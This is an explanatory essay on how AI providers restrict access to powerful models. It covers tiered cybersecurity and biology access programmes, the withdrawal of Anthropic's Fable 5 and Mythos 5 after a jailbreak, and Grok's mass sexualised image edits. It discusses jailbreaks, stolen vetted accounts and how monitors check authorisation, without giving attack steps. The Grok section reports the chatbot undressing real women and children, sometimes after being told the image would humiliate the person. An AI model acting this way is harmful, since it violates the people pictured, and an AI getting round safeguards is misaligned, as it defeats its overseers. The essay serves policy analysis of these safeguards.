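The formula also ignores who bears the loss. A filter that blocks 1% of legitimate use gets the same score whether every user loses one request in a hundred or a small group of security workers loses all of theirs. The people making the decision may bear little of the harm from either misuse or lost access, since the victims of misuse are mostly strangers to the provider. If a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it for its own research, outside scrutiny also declines, because the public learns less about what the company's best systems can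 do.

Some philosophers would object to adding up harms and benefits at all. In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, Mills (2024) accepts guardrails only to prevent accidental misuse or to proportionately prevent people from violating the rights of others. He argues that we have good reason to tolerate some other misuse for the sake of liberty. His rule would still allow a provider to block the burglar, who violates the rights of the company he robs. It would rule out many restrictions on speech and images that the provider merely finds distasteful, even if a calculation of harms and benefits favoured them.

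Averages also understate what access is worth to defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse the July 2026 break-in, which turned out to be the work of OpenAI's own agents. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), it first tried hosted frontier models, but its requests had to include real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an attack from the response to one. The company used GLM-5.2 instead. A count of false positives gives these blocked requests no more weight than a student's blocked homework question, though they came from a company in the middle of an attack.

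Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can help fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in the same article, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Each may be right about a different kind of defender. Hugging Face had the staff to set up another model during an emergency, while a hospital would probably need the defence built into software it already uses. Hugging Face was also fortunate that an open-weight model was good enough. If the work had required an ability that only the hosted models had, their safeguards would have left the company without help.

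## Tiered access: different capabilities for different users

The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face reacted to the content of its requests, regardless of who sent them. Under tiered access, the provider also considers who the user is, and gives different classes of user different capabilities at the same time. A student, a hospital's security team and a firm that tests networks can therefore ask the same question and get three different answers.

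### Tiers, stages and head starts

In a staged release, a provider gradually opens a model to more people until everyone has the same access as the first users. Under tiered access, someone who never qualifies may never get the same access. Providers also talk about giving defenders a head start, which means letting them use a powerful model before attackers have anything as good, so that they can repair their software in time. The head start ends when another developer releases a comparable model, even if the repairs aren't finished.

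Most programmes mix these approaches. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic instead gave it to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase through Project Glasswing, which it presented as a head start for defenders. The programme began with roughly 50 partners, and in June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic gave the public a restricted version of its next model and Glasswing members a version with fewer restrictions, which turned early access into a separate tier.

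OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The company published successive versions and shared the model with selected partners to give people time to study the effects. In 2022, the researcher Toby Shevlane described a broader approach called structured access, in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it through an interface that limits what they can do. Tiered access depends on the developer keeping control of the model, so it works only for hosted models.

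### The parts of a tier

To run a tier, a provider has to decide who may apply, how to check them, what to unlock, what to keep monitoring and when to take access away. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, covers most of these decisions in detail. Since October 2026, the programme has had three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
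|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews take longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

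For Defense Access, an individual shows a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also provides its registration details and confirms that it has basic account security. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also confirm that it runs background checks, uses company-controlled devices and limits outgoing network connections, and prove that it does red-team work. A testing firm can point to an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm without these must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers and provide a recent contract, report or client reference.

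Companies' own testing teams also have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The identical questions from the burglar and the administrator lacked this information. Anthropic still relies on the applicant's word, but if the statement is false, there is a named organisation to hold responsible.

Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards. Those for biology stay in place, and every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic also requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some organisations are exempt, and only they can join for now on Amazon's Bedrock service, which doesn't yet support human review of automated flags. When Anthropic relaxes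 the safeguards for exempt organisations, it also gives up much of its ability to investigate afterwards.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's plan for its own programme adds milder steps, such as reducing quotas, asking users to log in again or moving them to a lower tier. These steps would let OpenAI respond proportionately when the evidence is too weak to justify a ban.

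### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI's programme began as an identity check. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced that individuals who verified their identity would run into fewer blocks. The check used a photo of a government identity document, according to the software developer Willison (2026). In April, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added a top level with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model trained to refuse less, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

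OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how responses vary by access level. A user asks for code that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. With ordinary access, the user gets a warning or an offer of safer help, while with trusted access, the model writes the exploit. When the user then asks to run it against a live address, the model with trusted access declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the attack on a test server. Neither request mentions permission, so the responses differ only because of what OpenAI has established about the account.

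In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue switches off the software that screens cybersecurity requests, but the main model is still trained to refuse some of them. Daybreak Red adds models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits, each combination of model and screening completed.

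| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The 2.0% is a poor guide to what Blue access makes possible. Going by these figures, a thief who stole a Blue account would gain almost nothing, but in the same post, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a complete exploit. A model that refuses blunt requests may still do similar work when the task comes in another form.

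### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would require safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests because the company had tuned them conservatively to release the model safely and quickly. Within days, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend both models, as the next section describes.

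When Fable's classifiers block a request, the user gets an answer from an older, weaker model, which makes the restriction more targeted than a refusal would be. This fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Attackers also get the weaker model's answer, but that model has its own safeguards.

The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were mistakes, but the drop alone doesn't prove this, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers had started to miss attacks.

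Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, anyone who jailbreaks Fable gets much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. The upper tier is therefore only as secure as the lower tier's safeguards. This has become a serious problem since April, when the public had no version of the model to attack, given that the UK government's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

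OpenAI's latest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, is less exposed to this. Released in November, it is a version of GPT-6 Astra trained further for security research. OpenAI claims that it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If that is right, someone who jailbreaks Astra still lacks part of what the top tier offers. GPT-5.5-Cyber lacked this advantage because OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive.

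### Astra's limits

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After a halt to some internal work on the model, OpenAI released it in September 2026, in stages and with different tiers of access. The general version reached users gradually, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the frustration this caused, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

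OpenAI first let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work and planned to include Daybreak Blue members next, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name those organisations. Astra also has a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, which gives them less access than ordinary users have. Users don't apply for this tier and may not know they are in it, and legitimate work may be what put them there.

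Google also restricted early access when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model that month.

### Biology

Biology has similar programmes, though the companies have published less about how they work. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Claude Opus 5. Researchers can apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI also lets vetted organisations apply for wider access in biology.

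Most scientists don't seem to lose much by using the lower tier. On a general test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But virologists may lose far more than this average gap, because the classifiers are built to block the kind of work they ordinarily do.

Vetting is also harder to justify in biology than in cybersecurity. A provider can ask an applicant for proof that a network's owner agreed to an attack, but no one can give equivalent consent for an experiment on a virus. The provider has to rely on the applicant's employer and expertise, and expertise also makes misuse easier. Giving defenders early access helps less too, because a software company can release a patch in days, while a new vaccine takes much longer.

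### Access that a government approves

In most of these programmes, the company decides who gets access. On 2 June 2026, the White House issued an executive order under which developers would voluntarily let the US government examine certain models before any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which gives the European Commission's AI Office the power to demand information and evaluate models under published rules.

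The US government has also influenced which customers get access. After the June suspension, Anthropic waited for government approval before restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, a smaller group than before, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. More companies in the US and abroad have since gained access. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers before its wider release, and said this kind of approval should not become the default. Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

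Government involvement has some advantages. An intelligence agency may know that a plausible security firm is a front for a hostile state, which a company could not find out from registration papers. An official also doesn't earn money from each approval. But a government could advise on individual applicants and still publish the rules it applies to models, rather than keeping the threshold classified.

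Foreign customers have the most reason to worry, because the June suspension showed that even allies can lose access to a model overnight. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards building their own models or relying more on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. RUSI also questions how voluntary the arrangement is. The US government had recently designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a company in that position has little leverage to refuse a request.

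### The case for tiers

The main argument for tiers is that they are better targeted than one rule for everyone. Suppose 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers want help that a provider's ordinary safeguards refuse. The table shows what happens when the provider opens a tier, depending on who gets in. The targetedness ratio here treats everyone the provider stops as equally affected.

| Defenders admitted | Attackers admitted | Attackers stopped | Defenders stopped | Targetedness ratio |
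|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 30% | 1% | 99% | 70% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1% | 99% | 10% | 9.9 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 9 |

A tier that keeps out 99% of attackers is hardly better targeted than a flat refusal if most defenders never join, so simple forms and quick decisions help make a tier work. The ratio in the last row is almost as high as in the row above, but ten attackers get in instead of one. A provider might accept the extra attackers in return for admitting more defenders if the tier offers help with ordinary malware analysis, but probably shouldn't if it offers help with attacks on power grids. This is a good reason to make the upper tiers smaller and slower to join.

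A second advantage is that the provider has fewer accounts to watch closely. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If there were 5,000 and each account took an hour a month to review, the work would require about 31 full-time reviewers. Giving 1.2 billion users the same attention would require 7.5 million reviewers.

Those reviewers would have a harder job than their colleagues, though, because almost everyone in an upper tier asks for exploits, which makes the wording of a request poor evidence of misuse. They have to look at what the user is attacking and whether its owner agreed. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Such checks are probably a better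 use of monitoring than another classifier for dangerous words.

### Stolen and shared accounts

A vetted account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one because its owner has already passed the checks. At least a few unauthorised parties got access to Mythos Preview despite its short list of partners, according to The Verge Today. This claim is a single sentence from a weak source. It does not establish whether someone stole a login, a partner shared one or the parties got in another way, and it is not evidence that they did any harm.

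Providers have responded by making accounts harder to steal. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that a remote thief can't copy. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved networks. Anthropic made Defense Access members replace their API keys at least every seven days and set 15 December 2026 as the date to end long-lived keys in the program. Under the seven-day rule, the criminals who used a stolen Claude key for about three weeks would have lost it within a week, unless they still had access to the victim's systems and could steal the replacement.

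These measures do little to prevent misuse by people with legitimate access. An administrator who lost her job last week remains a vetted user until her former employer removes her. On Anthropic's Team plans, administrators can't limit Defense Access to some staff, so it also applies to users who don't work in security. The limits of 75 and 25 users in the upper tiers protect better against careless sharing. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit.

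Another solution is to give customers the model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product runs the model on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't use it to ask for an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a related scheme in which approved security firms use the company's restricted models on a client's behalf without giving the client access.

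This greatly reduces what a stolen account can do, but a description of an unrepaired flaw is also useful to an attacker. The provider therefore still has to make sure that customers scan only their own code, which is difficult with open-source code because anyone can download it.

### Defenders who are left out

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and volunteer maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, counting the new invitations, so it reached at most one in a thousand of them. Anthropic picked organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, which makes sense for a short list, but attackers can turn to organisations that aren't on it.

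A lack of money or staff can exclude users, just as formal rules can. Hospitals, school districts and water utilities often can't run such models themselves. OpenAI's attempt to find and repair flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA. A small utility couldn't afford a search on that scale even if it passed every identity check. OpenAI has offered $1 billion to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

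OpenAI also plans to reach small operators through intermediaries, such as their IT providers. One intermediary can serve many clients who would never apply alone, but it gives an attacker a single way into all of them. TechInformed cites a report by the security company Guardz in which abuse of remote-management tools, which IT providers use, accounted for 26% of detections.

Some researchers in the lower tiers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They have a point when an open-weight model can do the same task. For harder tasks, researchers can apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI accepts approved individuals at that level, including independent researchers, but Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access.

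### The power of the gatekeeper

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a source of competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent and data. Defensive cybersecurity is a critical source of revenue for OpenAI, according to Fortune, and both OpenAI and Anthropic offer their own products for finding flaws. A security firm that applies to either company for access may therefore be applying to a competitor.

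OpenAI uses clear criteria and automates the decisions as far as possible. It rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and in April its programme was open to far more people than Anthropic's. Willison found the contrast less impressive, because users who wanted the best tools still had to fill in a separate application form. Automation also has a drawback, because an attacker can prepare for a fixed list of requirements more easily than for an interview.

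RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for people who are denied access. Anthropic does fairly well on criteria, since its guide lists the documents applicants need and how long a decision should take. It does badly on recourse, because a rejected applicant can try again after seven days but the guide provides no appeal to anyone outside the company. An independent body that heard appeals, particularly from firms that compete with the provider, would be a modest remedy and wouldn't require the provider to lower its standards.

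### Whether tiers reduce harm

The evidence so far is mostly about benefits to defenders. Anthropic reports that Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws within about two months. OpenAI reports that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. International Business Times Australia notes that independent verification of these results is limited.

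A flaw that a defender has found but not repaired is still open to attack. Anthropic acknowledges that the slow part is now verifying and repairing flaws, not finding them. The number of repairs users have installed before attackers get a comparable model would therefore measure defenders' head start better than the number of flaws found. In one encouraging case, Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find in its Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security. Many organisations with vulnerable software, however, lack a skilled security team like Mozilla's.

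None of this shows whether tiers prevent misuse. The discoveries show that the models help defenders, but defenders might have found the same flaws if everyone had had access. We would need to know how many attacks the restriction stopped or delayed to judge whether it works, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an estimate. They could start by publishing simpler facts: how many applicants they reject, how many vetted accounts they later ban, and whether those accounts were used by impostors, people who had stolen them, or real security workers who broke the rules.

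## Withdrawing a model or feature from everyone

A withdrawal removes a released model or feature from all users, including those who have passed the provider's checks. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

Unlike an account ban, which removes one user for something the provider believes they did, a withdrawal affects people regardless of what they have done. A regional block affects everyone in one place. A provider can refuse connections from a country's internet addresses, or a government can have local networks block the service. Both methods depend on location, so people can often get around them with a VPN.

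When a provider retires a model on schedule, usually because a newer one has replaced it, customers get notice. A provider that withdraws a model because of misuse can't give months of notice, because people could keep misusing the model during that time. Customers who have built products on the model then have little or no time to prepare.

Some measures are harder to classify. Limiting a feature to paying subscribers is tiered access, because subscribers keep it. A provider that stops its model from making one kind of image for any user has withdrawn a feature, even though the model still runs. If the feature remains available in another of the provider's apps, the withdrawal is only partial.

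### The order to Anthropic

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 June. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

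Anthropic kept the models running. Shortly after 5 p.m., it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he gave no basis for considering the restrictions necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He seems to have given no evidence that the models were likely to reach those users.

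Officials may have had a second reason. According to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a person familiar with the matter said officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan describe a related dispute over Anthropic's addition of about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. If that firm was the main concern, Anthropic had already addressed it with a much narrower measure.

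None of the public evidence came from monitoring real misuse. Anthropic required 30-day retention of Fable data, but neither of its posts about the suspension reports a search for other people using Amazon's technique. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That isn't strong evidence of safety after only three days of public use, because an attacker could have been preparing an attack that would take weeks.

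### Why everyone lost access

The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A regional block would not have been enough, because the directive also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export, known as a deemed export.

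Identity checks like those some API customers already pass might not have solved the problem either. A driving licence shows who someone is but often not their citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that a foreign employee could also reach the models indirectly, through a company's internal tools or automated agents, so Anthropic would also have had to know the nationality of its customers' staff.

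Fixing the safeguards would have been a narrower measure than withdrawing the models. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic had told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that people could do the same with other models, and that it didn't show a flaw in Fable's safety systems.

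The two sides also disagree about the release itself. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complained that Anthropic had released Fable knowing a jailbreak could happen, while Anthropic said it had the government's explicit approval. Both claims can be true. Anthropic said at launch that it probably couldn't make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so approving Fable meant accepting that someone would find one.

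Anthropic probably could not have made a proper repair in 90 minutes, because it had to train an improved classifier. A cruder option was to send every security-related request to an older model, as already happened with requests that Fable's classifiers blocked. Defenders would have lost Fable's help with security, but other users would have kept the model. However, software would still have had to recognise the security requests, and Amazon's researchers had just got past software of that kind.

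### Whether Fable was more dangerous than other models

Anthropic tested whether other models could do the work described in Amazon's report and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. All eight models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

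More than a hundred security leaders and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that models of Mythos's class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

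The letter and Anthropic's account support each other less than they seem to. Anthropic agreed that Amazon's findings were unremarkable, but it also wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If that is true, the signatories may have been right about this jailbreak, but they were wrong about Mythos in general.

The tests on other models are good evidence that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new, though Anthropic ran them itself and had a strong interest in the result. They can't rule out that another technique would unlock what only Mythos can do, and government officials may have treated one successful bypass as a sign that others would follow. But as Anthropic pointed out, few models could stay on the market if any bypass were enough to justify withdrawal.

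An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That explains why the government singled out Anthropic, but not how it measured the bar. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether public models had the same capability, whether the Commerce Department had tested them all against one standard, and what would lead it to lift the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

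In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI, the government's testing centre, is the part of the department that assesses models. He also said that no other department had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require such a review.

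### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable remained unavailable. Fable, the public version, therefore came back later than Mythos 5, even though it had stronger safeguards. This order makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the models, because it could vet the listed institutions but not the public.

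The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, it's harder to see why the models had to be withdrawn.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models relevant to national security, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, computing power for research, and staff to work alongside its testers. The technical repair and these promises came together, so outsiders can't tell which persuaded Lutnick.

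The public was without Fable for about 19 days. Security teams lost it just as they were preparing for more AI-assisted attacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes the open letter's complaint that the action had "taken the best models away from defenders". Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated that they depended on decisions in Washington. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that investors now had to consider that the government might switch off its models again. Some disruption continued after Fable returned, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

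To avoid another such dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would have made the argument in June more precise. But the companies drafting it include developers whose own models would be assessed with it, and Anthropic's published outline doesn't include a score at which a company should withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises only to begin "preliminary mitigations" immediately.

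### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter a photograph and it would post the result. In late December 2025, they began asking it to undress real women and children or put them in bikinis, and the harm was visible to anyone. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini.

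Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times analysed 525,000 of them with two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual or not. They also checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and counted men and children too. It classified about 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, so the group estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone could put that total anywhere from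 about 19,000 to 28,000.

The two estimates used different definitions, and the Center counted any image of a person in swimwear. Neither estimate shows how many of the people pictured had consented. But even the lower one is very large, and public complaints from women in the pictures show that many had not consented.

Outsiders were able to make these counts because Grok posted its images publicly. It isn't known what xAI's own monitoring had shown. The company did notice the traffic. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in its history, without mentioning the images.

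The restrictions came in steps.

| Date (2026) | Measure | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers | Subscribers could still use them, and so could free users by other routes |
| From 10 January | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok | People elsewhere could still use it |
| 14 January | X stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | Grok's own app and website still made sexual images |
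| 14 January | X announced regional blocks on generating such images where they are illegal | The blocks covered Grok on X, not the separate app |

X first tried tiered access, with a paid subscription as the only requirement. This significantly reduced the number of images, but people who pay for an account don't necessarily have better intentions. A payment record might at least help to trace someone who misuses the tool. Free users could no longer ask Grok for edits in public replies, but they could still use the editing tool on X's desktop site or by long-pressing an image in the app, according to TechSpot.

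Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the second step, a partial withdrawal, applied to everyone on X, including premium subscribers. Grok's public account then largely ignored requests for bikini images, though it still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Much less had changed in private. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with fully clothed photographs of themselves. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua, including 17 after a reporter had told it that the image would humiliate the person. The sample is small, and the round began on the day X announced its changes, but 45 successes are too many to be a rare lapse. xAI repeatedly answered Reuters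 with the stock phrase "Legacy Media Lies", according to The Independent.

### What the national blocks achieved

The national blocks cut off the whole chatbot, so a student in Jakarta lost help with homework because other people were using it to undress people in photographs. The blocks also protected residents poorly, because someone in another country could still use Grok to edit an Indonesian woman's picture and post it on X.

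Blocks give a government something to bargain with. Malaysia suspended Grok on 11 January and restored it nearly two weeks later, after confirming that X had added safety measures, according to the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2026). AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that Indonesia restored access on 1 February, on condition that X keep a written promise to obey Indonesian laws. X told the Indonesian ministry that it had restricted certain features, according to Associated Press' *Indonesia lets Grok back online under supervision*. X's worldwide restriction came four days after the first block, but X also faced investigations elsewhere and a public outcry, so the blocks may not have caused the restriction.

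### A feared catastrophe and a visible flood

With Grok, the base rate of sexualised images was so high that even a mediocre filter would have worked. If 41% of images are sexualised, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 10% of the others, about 86% of the images it blocks are sexualised.

X could also have stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing and left the rest of the chatbot alone. Legitimate users would have lost little, such as the ability to make harmless joke images of themselves. The New York Times estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so each day of delay did measurable harm. X waited about two weeks from the start of the surge before it withdrew the feature from its public account. It could have acted on the second or third day, without waiting for a careful count, and restored the feature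 later if the early reports had proved exaggerated.

Nobody could count the harm in the Fable case, because the government feared a rare event that had not happened. Such a withdrawal can still be justified, but whether it is depends on figures that are hard to obtain. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 100 million people each lose a dollar's worth of use a day for 19 days, or $1.9 billion in total. If the feared attack would cause $100 billion of damage, the withdrawal is worthwhile only if it makes the attack at least 1.9 percentage points less likely. Attacks that people could carry out just as well with another model don't count towards that reduction.

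The government may have had classified evidence that made the threat look this serious. It could have told Anthropic more than it did, and given Congress a confidential account, without publishing all of that evidence. On the public evidence, a short restriction on Fable's security functions would have been easier to defend than withdrawing both models from everyone.

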